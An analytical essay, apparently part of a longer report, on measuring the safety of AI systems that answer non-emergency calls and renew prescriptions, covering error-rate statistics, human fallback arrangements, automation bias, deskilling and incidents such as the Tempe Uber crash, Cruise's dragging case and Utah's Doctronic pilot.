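CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that Lake County's software, AVA, handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, but also that it has taken more than 444,000 calls this year. The larger figure appears to be for the whole centre, since Lake County Emergency Communications says its staff answer more than 670,000 calls a year. If so, AVA takes roughly a tenth of the calls. A staff member checks AVA's work, but the county hasn't published the results of those checks.

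Norfolk's software went live at the end of September 2026, so its record is very short. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that staff are handling about a third fewer non-emergency calls. WTKR reports that the AI handles more than 40% of non-emergency calls. The software is supposed to transfer callers to a person if they need police or firefighters.

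Norfolk receives daily reports from the supplier, Amazon, on how many calls the software handles and how often it resolves a question without transferring the caller. These figures are useful for judging convenience but poor for judging safety, because a call may count as resolved if someone with chest pain asks for a clinic's number, gets it and hangs up. Officials can read the transcripts, but they told WTKR that they look for questions the software could not answer. That review would miss an emergency that the software mishandled with a confident answer.

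Craighead County has disclosed an error by its AI call software, "Lezle". Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that Lezle took close to 5,000 calls in its first two months and handled more than half of them without a dispatcher. Very early on, it told some people who called about car crashes to file a report online. The county sends an officer to every crash, so these callers should have reached a dispatcher.

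The county has not said how many callers this affected or whether anyone was hurt. The software immediately transfers callers who say "emergency", "breathing" or "fire", but someone can report a crash without using any of those words. Dispatchers report such errors to administrators, who correct them or refer them to the programmer. Meanwhile, each caller who gave up and filled in the form would have counted as work saved.

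So far, even a perfect record from these centres would prove little. The table is based on a guess that one caller in 1,000 has a real emergency, because none of the centres has published the true share.

| | Calls | Emergencies, if 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound on the miss rate if the AI missed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craighead County, first two months | 5,000 | 5 | 45% |
| Lake County, six months | 35,000 | 35 | 8% |
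| Norfolk, its own forecast | 50,000 | 50 | 6% |

### Why these records cannot be set against human error rates

The software and the staff answer different callers, so their raw error rates aren't comparable. Most people who ring a non-emergency line have already decided that they don't have an emergency. Arlington County's *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* reports more than three times as many administrative calls as emergency calls in 2022 (264,414 against 78,552). In New Orleans, calls are selected even more narrowly, by location, time and whether the caller says "yes". Reweighting the calls, as Waymo does with its miles, would require miss rates for each type of call, for both the software and the staff, and none of these centres has published any.

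The software can also raise the staff's error rate by taking easy calls away from them. Norfolk's staff had answered more than 130,000 emergency and 100,000 non-emergency calls by early October. If they had missed 100 emergencies among those 230,000 calls, their error rate would have been 0.043%. If software had taken 40,000 questions about rubbish collection and storm shelters, the staff would have missed the same 100 emergencies among 190,000 calls, and their error rate would have been 0.053%, about a fifth higher.

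Some of the benefit goes to people the AI never speaks to, because fewer non-emergency calls mean shorter queues. If operators always answer waiting 911 calls first, the average wait for a 911 caller is

C × s / [c(1 − ρ)],

where C is the chance that all operators are busy, s is the average length of a call, c is the number of operators and ρ is the share of their combined time that 911 calls take up. (This standard formula assumes that calls arrive at random and vary widely in length.) The table applies it to an invented centre that receives 70 emergency and 50 non-emergency calls an hour, at three minutes each.

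| | All operators busy | Average wait, 911 | Average wait, non-emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 operators, no software | 36% of the time | 14 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 8 operators, software takes 20 non-emergency calls an hour | 17% | 7 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 7 operators, software takes 20 non-emergency calls an hour | 32% | 17 seconds | 58 seconds |

The software halves the wait for 911 callers, although it never answers 911 calls. A comparison of error rates would leave out this benefit, which could matter more than a few mistakes on the non-emergency line. If the centre leaves one post in eight unfilled, however, 911 callers wait slightly longer than they did before the software was introduced. Norfolk and Lake County both say they are not using AI to replace staff. The software takes the same number of calls in the last two rows, so a workload figure can't show whether emergency callers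 are better off.

The real gain is probably smaller than in the table, because the software handles the short calls. In Craighead County it saved 70 hours of work. If those hours cover about 2,800 calls (56% of 5,000), each call would have taken a dispatcher only a minute and a half on average.

Measured waiting times would show whether AI had shortened waits only if nothing else changed at the same time. The manager of Norfolk's call centre told WTKR that its vacancy rate had fallen from about 50% two years earlier to nearly single digits, so new staff could explain any improvement in answering times. He gave no data showing that emergency response had become faster.

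DeKalb County in Georgia has published waiting times. WSB-TV's *Nearly 93K DeKalb 911 calls took more than 40 seconds to answer* describes an audit of 622,000 calls. The county answered 65% of them within 15 seconds, while about 15% waited more than 40 seconds or got no answer. After the county installed a new phone system in November 2025, the share answered within 20 seconds rose from 71% to 81%. But the county also spent more than $9 million on technology, including transcription, translation and better location data. It lists virtual agents for routine questions as both a new capability and a plan, so they may not have been in use yet, and AI may have had little or nothing to do with the improvement.

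### What a centre would have to publish

A centre doesn't need a randomised trial to publish a useful record. At a minimum, it would have to report the following for each month and each version of the software:

- How many calls the AI answered, how many it transferred to a person, how many it closed itself and how many callers hung up partway through. The centre should also say which callers the AI is allowed to answer and how long it was out of service.
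- How many of those callers had a real emergency, under a definition that the centre fixed in advance. This is the at-risk denominator.
- How many of the emergencies the AI missed or delayed, and for how long. The count should include errors that engineers have since corrected.
- How the centre looked for missed emergencies, including how many closed calls people reviewed, how they chose them, and whether anyone checked later 911 calls, ambulance records and deaths.
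- How often call-takers missed emergencies on the same kinds of call, found by the same methods.
- How long callers waited on both lines, how many gave up and how many operators were on duty, before and after the AI arrived. The slowest answers matter as well as the average.
- The same error counts for callers who speak little English and for any other group that the software might understand less well.

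The second and third items are the hardest to supply, because an emergency that the AI missed looks like any other closed call. Suppose the AI transfers 200 real emergencies to a person and closes 30,000 other calls itself. Reviewers listen to 3,000 of the closed calls, chosen at random, and find no emergencies. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the closed calls, or about 30, could still have been emergencies. The AI could therefore have missed 30 of 230 emergencies, or 13%. To reduce that upper limit from 30 to five, reviewers would have to listen to about 12,000 closed calls and still find no emergencies.

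Matching phone numbers takes much less work. If 300 of the 30,000 callers called 911 again within a day, reviewers could listen to all 300 first calls and find most of the cases in which the caller tried again. They would still miss anyone who used another phone, drove to hospital or died, so the centre also needs the random sample and the medical records.

Small centres could also pool their results. Aurelian, which makes Lake County's software, told CBS News that it serves more than 60 agencies. If each agency sent it half as many calls as Lake County does, Aurelian would receive about a million calls every six months. With one emergency in 1,000 calls, about 1,000 of those would be at-risk cases. If the software handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%, compared with 8% for Lake County alone. Each centre would still have to publish its own counts,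 because a low pooled rate could hide one county where the software regularly fails to understand callers.

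## Whether a human fallback catches the errors

Centres usually answer concerns about AI errors by pointing to the people who work alongside the software. In Copenhagen a dispatcher makes the decision, in San Diego the software passes unclear calls to the 911 queue, and in Lake County a staff member checks its work. A *human fallback* is a person who takes over from a system, checks it or overrides it when it is unsure, wrong or out of service. The safety this adds depends on what the person has to do and how often they succeed when the system fails.

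### Four arrangements and one formula

| Arrangement | What the person does | How an error typically gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Makes the decision with the system's suggestion in view | The person follows a wrong suggestion or ignores a right one | Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each decision the system proposes | Accepting becomes a habit | Staff who review gun alerts from school cameras |
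| Handover | Takes the cases that the system passes on | The system is wrong but confident, so it passes nothing on | San Diego's non-emergency line |
| Monitoring | Watches the system work and steps in | The person looks away or notices too late | A driver using Tesla's FSD |

The same formula applies to all of them:

P(error gets through) = P(system errs) × P(person fails, given that error).

Suppose software misses 1 in 1,000 urgent calls. If people catch 95% of those misses, 1 urgent call in 20,000 goes undetected. If they catch only half, because the calls that are hard for the software are also hard for people, 1 in 2,000 does. Ten times as many callers then come to harm, even though the software's error rate is the same.

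The staff's ordinary miss rate is the correct second factor only if people and software make their mistakes independently. They evidently didn't in Copenhagen, where the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer (Hildt, 2025, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*).

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many of the model's misses dispatchers caught. Dispatchers recognised about 860 of the 1,110 arrests, and the model flagged about 943. Among the 654 flagged arrests in the trial's analysis, dispatchers recognised 600, or 92%. At that rate they would have recognised about 865 of the 943, which is more than the 860 they recognised in total. So they may have caught almost none of the 167 arrests that the model missed. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would have caught about 129. The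 estimate is rough because the analysis left out some 290 flagged arrests. But even if dispatchers recognised only 60% of those, they caught about half of the model's misses, well below their overall rate of 77.5%.

### Handing over when the system is unsure

A system that handed a person every case it was about to get wrong would need no other check. Designers try to approximate this with a confidence score. The software handles a case itself if the score is above a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person. The table shows the effect of different thresholds on an invented set of 10,000 calls.

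| Threshold | Calls the software handles | Errors among them | Error rate | Calls handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 305 | 3.05% | 0 |
| 80% | 9,000 | 105 | 1.17% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 7,500 | 30 | 0.40% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.10% | 5,000 |

With each increase in the threshold, staff take more calls for each additional error avoided. The first 1,000 calls handed over contain 200 of the software's errors, so staff take five calls for each error avoided. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% takes 20 calls per additional error avoided, and raising it from 95% to 99% takes 100.

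Handing a call to staff also helps only if they are more likely to get it right. In the last step, the software is wrong on 25 of the 2,500 extra calls, or 1%. If staff get 2% of such calls wrong, the higher threshold reduces the software's error rate but increases the service's total errors. The staff's average error rate isn't enough to show whether they would do better on these calls, because calls on which the software has low confidence are probably harder than average for people too.

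The five errors in the bottom row are the most troublesome. The software was more than 99% confident in all of them, so it would never have passed any of them to a person. The same was true of the psychiatric chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, in every emergency they missed. A centre therefore needs a way to find errors that doesn't depend on the software's confidence, such as a fixed rule that transfers anyone who mentions breathing. It could also have people check a random sample of the calls in which the software was confident.

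Confidence scores can also become misleading when conditions change. A threshold set on last year's calls keeps its error rate only while new calls resemble the old ones, and software can give a very high confidence score to a new kind of call.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

When a person sees the system's answer before deciding, a wrong answer can cause a mistake the person would not have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

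| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The second factor in the formula would have been about 0.55 with them as the fallback for this system, and about 0.80 with the inexperienced group.

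Those figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so they don't isolate the harm done by bad advice. The errors were also far more common than they should be in a tool on sale, and it isn't clear which way that biases the result. Frequent errors give readers more reason to become suspicious, so rarer errors might get through even more easily.

A 2025 experiment on brain scans comes closer to isolating the effect, because its readers saw the same scans with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 cases for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Some of the AI's markings were false. On those scans, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to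 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. If the nine readers were split evenly, three people produced each group's 30 readings, so the very experienced group's unchanged result could easily be luck. The experiment also tested only whether people reject false alarms on these scans, whereas the greater danger on an emergency line is that people are reassured when the AI fails to flag an emergency.

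*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) looks more closely at what counts as over-reliance, using a simulation in which trainee radiologists received some deliberately wrong suggestions. It scored a response as biased if it matched the wrong suggestion instead of the correct answer. It also grouped ratings that lead to the same treatment, so that trivial differences didn't count. This refinement is sensible, but the score still includes mistakes that trainees would have made unaided.

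Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer should make the two judgements more independent, but not fully independent. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Software that agrees with a dispatcher who has wrongly judged a call harmless could similarly reassure them.

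People can also fail by ignoring correct advice, as dispatchers in Copenhagen often did. Hildt points out that nobody has studied why. She suggests several possible reasons: poor training, lack of trust, the many false alerts and the lack of an explanation with each alert. An explanation might help a dispatcher tell a true alert from a false one, but reading it takes time during a call in which seconds matter.

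Experience may make people more resistant to both wrong and right advice, so a human fallback that resists wrong advice may also benefit little from right advice. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) before, during and after they used software that marks possible polyps. With the software, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. Experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think some experienced doctors may have been averse to the software, and some found its warning sound disturbing.

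### Skills and attention that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to take over when an automated system fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. Taking over requires skills the operator no longer practises. It also requires knowing what has been happening, which is difficult for someone who wasn't doing the work. Meanwhile, the operator must watch for something that almost never happens, which even motivated people cannot do well for more than about half an hour.

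Her argument implies that the two factors in the formula can move in opposite directions. Suppose an update halves the software's misses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but because staff now see errors less often, they catch only 80% of them instead of 95%. The rate of errors missed by both the software and the staff then rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000.

The best-known evidence on fading skill is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 1,443 examinations done without AI at four centres, some before the centres began using AI routinely and some after.

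In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before they started using AI and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The central estimate implies that doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about a fifth of the examinations where they would previously have found one.

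The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes between them, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed to the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for a similar reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. A later Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, and an editorial about the finding was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. However, doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

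Pedersen and colleagues found no loss of skill either. After the software's removal, their experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2% of examinations, against 28.3% at the start. But the confidence interval (an odds ratio of 0.76 to 1.12) still allows a fall of about 5 points, almost as large as the one in the Polish study. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, much like call centre staff whose software goes down for an afternoon. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so a temporary loss could have worn off.

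### A test car in Tempe

Lost attention can matter more than lost skill. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automated system failed. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

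| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle, then at other moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and relied on the operator to act |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
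| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The investigators concluded that an attentive operator, watching the road throughout, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An operator who waited for the system to reach its limit would have had 1.2 seconds, or about 70 feet at that speed, which is barely enough to react. The human fallback could therefore work only if the operator monitored the road continuously, and she had been monitoring for 19 minutes on her second drive of the same route that evening.

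Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. Its system would not brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer avoid. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber later restored the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time.

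### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In the second case, the people checking the system were right, but the police came anyway. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert to look for guns in security camera images. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a student holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

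- At 7:04 p.m. the software issued the alert.
- By 7:06 three reviewers had looked at it and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23 the first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on the student, according to The Baltimore Banner. The Banner quotes a report by the state's inspector general for education that explains how the principal missed the cancellation. The alert arrived as a text message with a link to a video. The principal opened the video and enlarged the image, which on a phone can cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds.

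The principal, like most of the 15 people who received the alert, got it for information only. Ten of the 15 worked for the police, as did one of the three reviewers, so someone in the police department knew the alert was false 11 minutes before the principal reported it. WMAR-2 News also reports the finding that the schools lose control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

A test of the reviewers alone would have counted this case as a success, because they caught the error within two minutes. The warning still reached the police because it had two routes to them and the cancellation blocked only one. An emergency service could have the same weakness if a dispatcher corrected a wrong priority on one screen but the ambulance crew's screen still showed the old priority.

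The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using the supplier's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The schools said they had trained principals before switching the software on, but could not produce attendance records. Reviewers could also make the opposite error and cancel an alert about a real gun out of habit, because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts so far have required the police and cancelling is nearly always correct.

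### When everyone needs the fallback at once

Even fallback staff who would catch an error can't help a caller who doesn't reach them in time. Centres save money by sharing a few such staff among many calls, which works only while few calls need them.

In an invented example, a centre's software answers 200 calls an hour and hands over 10% of them to three operators, who spend three minutes on each. At 20 handovers an hour, the queueing formula used earlier for non-emergency lines gives an average wait of 8 seconds. Doubling the handovers to 40 an hour raises the wait tenfold, to 80 seconds. Then a storm triples the calls to 600 an hour, and the software hands over 20% of them because callers are frightened and lines are noisy. The operators now receive 120 handovers an hour but can handle only 60. After an hour, 60 people are waiting, and the next caller to join them will wait about an hour.

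An outage is worse, because every call then goes to the operators, and centres that have saved more on staff are less able to cope. Even on an ordinary day, an outage would send 200 calls an hour to operators who can handle 60.

The centre could lower the confidence threshold during a surge so that the software hands over less. In the earlier table, lowering it from 95% to 80% cuts handovers from 2,500 to 1,000 but raises the software's errors from 30 to 105. Accepting more errors at the centre's busiest time may be reasonable if the alternative is an hour in a queue.

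If software answers only when all operators are busy, as in New Orleans, a caller it hands over goes back to the queue. A safety argument therefore can't assume that an operator will step in immediately.

### An imperfect check on people

People make mistakes too, and the formula works just as well with their roles reversed. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing an AI system alone understates its value as a second check. The paper responds to a study of laboratory safety by Zhou and colleagues, which judged current models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a person who notices 80% of hazards misses 20%, and that an AI check which misses 30% of those leaves only

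0.20 × 0.30 = 6%.

If a tired researcher on a night shift notices only half the hazards, the same check would reduce the misses from 50% to 15%. Fatigue doesn't affect software, so the check helps most when people are missing the most hazards.

These results assume independent errors. The human and the machine could both miss anywhere from 0% to 20% of hazards, depending on how much their errors overlap. Radpour acknowledges this and considers it most dangerous when people defer uncritically to a wrong answer, but expects the errors of an advisory check to stay largely separate from human lapses. Copenhagen is a counterexample, at least for hard calls. Errors are more likely to be independent when the human's attention lapses, since an exhausted dispatcher may miss a call that a machine would easily catch.

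The AI can still reduce misses even if it and the person miss many of the same hazards. If the AI catches only 35% of the hazards that the person misses, half as many as it would if their errors were independent, misses fall from 20% to 13%, about a third fewer. But people may look less carefully because they expect the AI to catch things, and in this example the gain would disappear once the person's own detection rate had fallen from 80% to about 69%. A large gain is possible in practice, since one clinical study that Radpour cites found that diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% with AI support.

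Radpour regards a false alarm as a minor inconvenience compared with a missed hazard. That may be fair in a laboratory, where checking a warning takes a minute, but in an emergency service a false alarm can tie up an ambulance. The argument also supports only adding AI to assist a competent person, so a centre can't use it to justify removing that person and relying on a check that misses 30% of hazards.

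### Measuring the fallback

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but this doesn't show that they will do so in time. Before the centre relies on a human fallback in a safety argument, it has to measure how often the fallback catches errors, how long it takes and how many cases it can handle at once.

Real errors are too rare for the centre to measure how often people catch them. If software misses 1 in 1,000 urgent calls, the centre needs about 100,000 urgent calls to see 100 misses. It can instead plant known errors, called *seeded errors*, among the cases that people review, using recordings so that no caller is at risk.

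Seeding can save an enormous amount of testing. To show directly that no more than 1 urgent call in 20,000 gets past both software and staff, a centre would need about 60,000 urgent calls without a failure. If it measures the two factors separately, about 3,700 urgent calls without a miss by the software would bound its rate at 1 in 1,000, and 72 seeded errors, all caught, would bound the staff's failure rate at 5%. (These figures use 97.5% confidence for each bound, so that both hold together with at least 95%.)

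The smaller sample is justified only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Testers should take them from the software's own past mistakes, including those it made with high confidence, rather than write obvious ones. Seeded errors also have to be rare, because staff who find one in every tenth case will look harder than staff who might meet a real error twice a year. At one in 200 cases, the 72 seeded errors would require staff to review 14,400 cases, which is still far easier than finding 60,000 urgent calls.

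The time to takeover should run from when the system goes wrong until the correct action takes effect. In Baltimore County, measuring only until the reviewers pressed "cancel" would have given two minutes, although the police response went ahead anyway. The centre should report the slowest takeovers as well as the average, and compare them with the time available, because a 20-second takeover is quick for a broken hip but harmful for a cardiac arrest and too late in a car.

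To measure capacity, the centre could replay its busiest hour with the usual number of staff on duty, once with the software working and once with it handing over every call, and record the share of callers who reach a person in time. If staff catch 95% of the errors they see but reach only 80% of the affected callers in time, they catch 76% of the errors overall. If the software misses 1 in 1,000 urgent calls, about 1 in 4,200 then gets past both the software and the staff, compared with 1 in 20,000 if staff reached every affected caller in time.

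## Incident reports, staged release and rules for stopping

Planted errors and replayed calls only test for failures that somebody has thought of. Other kinds appear once the system is in use, usually one case at a time, and someone then has to decide whether to keep using it.

### What one incident can show

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian, who then came into contact with a driverless taxi, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $1.5M for Failing to Report Crash Details*. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to NHTSA, the pedestrian fell under the taxi, which stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

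That one case proved that the taxi could drive on with a person trapped beneath it. It also showed that the failure was in what the taxi did after the collision. An injury crash counts as one crash whether or not the car stays still afterwards, so Cruise could have halved its crash rate without fixing this fault.

The case could not show how often the fault would cause harm. When one event is observed over any distance, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it. Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure here, because the relevant cases are collisions that leave someone under the car. If this was Cruise's first such collision, its record was one failure in one case, which is consistent, at the same confidence level, with any failure rate from 2.5% to 100%.

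On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately and with no end date, without waiting for a better estimate of the risk (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). After an earlier incident with a fire truck, it had only asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported. Halving a fleet halves the expected number of failures but leaves each remaining car as likely to fail as before. That may be enough when the concern is a high rate of ordinary crashes, but it is harder to defend once a specific and severe fault is known.

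Waymo's cars have reportedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Cars that do this normally hit nobody, so there is no crash report or insurance claim. If a fleet met 5,000 stopped buses over 50 million miles and illegally passed 50 of them, it would fail at one stopped bus in 100, but its crash rate could still be far below that of human drivers. To measure the failure rate, the company would have to count all the stopped buses its cars meet, as well as the ones they illegally pass.

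### Failures that never become reports

Cruise was slow to report its crash fully in writing, even though there was a video, an injured person and a federal duty to report. On 3 October Cruise showed NHTSA a video that included the aftermath, but it left the dragging out of both its written report that day and its ten-day report. It first described the dragging in an update the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. Until then, anyone relying on the written reports would have seen an ordinary collision. NHTSA described several of Cruise's reports as incomplete, and Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith.

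A wrong answer given by telephone leaves little evidence. It enters a centre's log as a failure only if the caller or a relative suspects the answer rather than the illness, knows whom to tell and complains, and someone at the centre then matches the complaint to the call. If each step happens half the time, the log contains only one in 16 harmful failures. The log is also biased towards mild cases, because the callers most able to report a mistake are those who recovered from it.

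Near misses are also useful evidence because they are more common than deaths, can reveal the same fault, and involve people who can still explain what happened. If the software sends an emergency caller a web link, the fault is the same whether the caller rings back and gets an ambulance in time or never rings back. In Craighead County, the software told crash callers to file a report online. Those calls were near misses if none of the callers came to harm.

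In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) write that safety analysts would usually prefer to count every potential accident, but often have data only on the serious ones. They point to aviation, which for decades has required reports of severe incidents as well as accidents, and where the accident rate has kept falling. Reporting is surely not the only reason for that fall.

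The number of near-miss reports is a poor measure of the failure rate. A centre that thanks staff for reporting will receive more reports than one that blames them, and a sudden drop may only mean that staff have given up reporting.

Public databases of AI incidents have a similar weakness. OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* classifies the city's software as a "hazard" because harm is plausible but nobody has reported any. The entry is AI-generated and draws on news coverage. A count of such entries depends on what journalists noticed, and it can't give an incident rate without the number of times the systems were used.

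### Releasing a system in stages

If some failures appear only in use, it makes sense to keep early use small. San Francisco had asked for this before the Cruise suspension. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023) recalls that the city wanted the state to set safety requirements first and then allow expansion in increments. For call-handling software, a cautious sequence would look like this:

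| Stage | Who acts on the software's output | What the centre can learn | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running on live calls | Nobody | Misses and false alarms on real calls | How staff and callers respond |
| Full human review | A person, after checking each decision | Where reviewers disagree with the software | How it performs without them |
| Sampled review | The software, with some decisions checked later | Common errors | Most rare errors |
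| Wider use | The software | Outcomes, if the centre links its records | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

The control group in Copenhagen was a form of silent running, since the computer logged the alerts but showed them to nobody. Software that questions callers is harder to test this way because the caller answers only the call-taker's questions, which is also a problem when testing on recordings.

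The difficult decision is when to reduce human review. Utah has published a numerical threshold for it.

### Utah's first 250 patients

Since January 2026, software from the company Doctronic has been processing requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 drugs and sets out three phases:

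- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal decision afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The software may not start new prescriptions or renew controlled substances, and it passes complicated cases to a physician.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but its review plan sets no score that the software must reach. The only threshold is a number of patients. If no patient received a dangerous renewal, the upper bound on the rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. The first 250 patients average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, although some patients renew several. The drugs include blood thinners and one for irregular heartbeat, and a mistake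 with any of these could be much worse than a mistake with a vitamin.

Other descriptions of the threshold differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts it at 250 prescriptions per class of medication, which would be 2,250 for the nine listed classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, or roughly 100 patients instead of 1,000. Stanford's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) matches the official text on the first 250 patients.

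The last phase would find rare errors slowly. If the software handled 10,000 renewals in a month and 10 were dangerous, a 5% sample would contain none of the 10 about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would contain none about 35% of the time.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. This count is generous because a case fails only if both physicians object. Most disagreements over referrals were of the safer kind, in which reviewers found the software overly cautious, as they did for 31%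 of referrals.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, about three months in, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is weak evidence of safety, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report only adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". The state has since begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

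### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Utah's phases include no justification for going from 250 clean cases to 1,000 more. Bishop and colleagues, at City, University of London, have a method for working out how large the next step can be. They calculate how much further a system can operate before the chance of even one failure exceeds an agreed limit, an amount they call the *confidence horizon*. This doesn't require proving a very low failure rate for all time.

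The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault capable of causing the failure. If there is such a fault, let x be the chance that it would have stayed hidden throughout the operation so far. The chance of getting through a further period k times as long is then

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. With P = 92% and k = 5, that value is about 69%, meaning that a fault would have stayed hidden about 69% of the time, and the answer is 95%. The table applies Bishop and colleagues' results to 10,000 calls without a failure.

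| Confidence beforehand that there is no such fault | Further calls with a 95% chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 72% | 5,000 |
| 82% | 10,000 |
| 92% | 50,000 |

A record without failures therefore supports a modest expansion of use even for a sceptic, but a very large expansion still depends on prior confidence in the system, as Littlewood and Strigini found.

Expansion also uses up the horizon faster. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. At k = 5, this gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for those five vehicles. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it at 15 months or more. A county that extends its software from one town to ten has the same problem, because calls arrive ten times as fast.

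The main weakness is P, because it is hard to see why anyone should be 92% sure that a language model answering the telephone has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues accept that such confidence is justified only for simple, well-verified systems. For complex machine-learning systems, they suggest using confidence that the failure rate is very low, which gives nearly the same answer over a short period. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single failure removes all the confidence built up until then.

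### Withdrawal in place of proof

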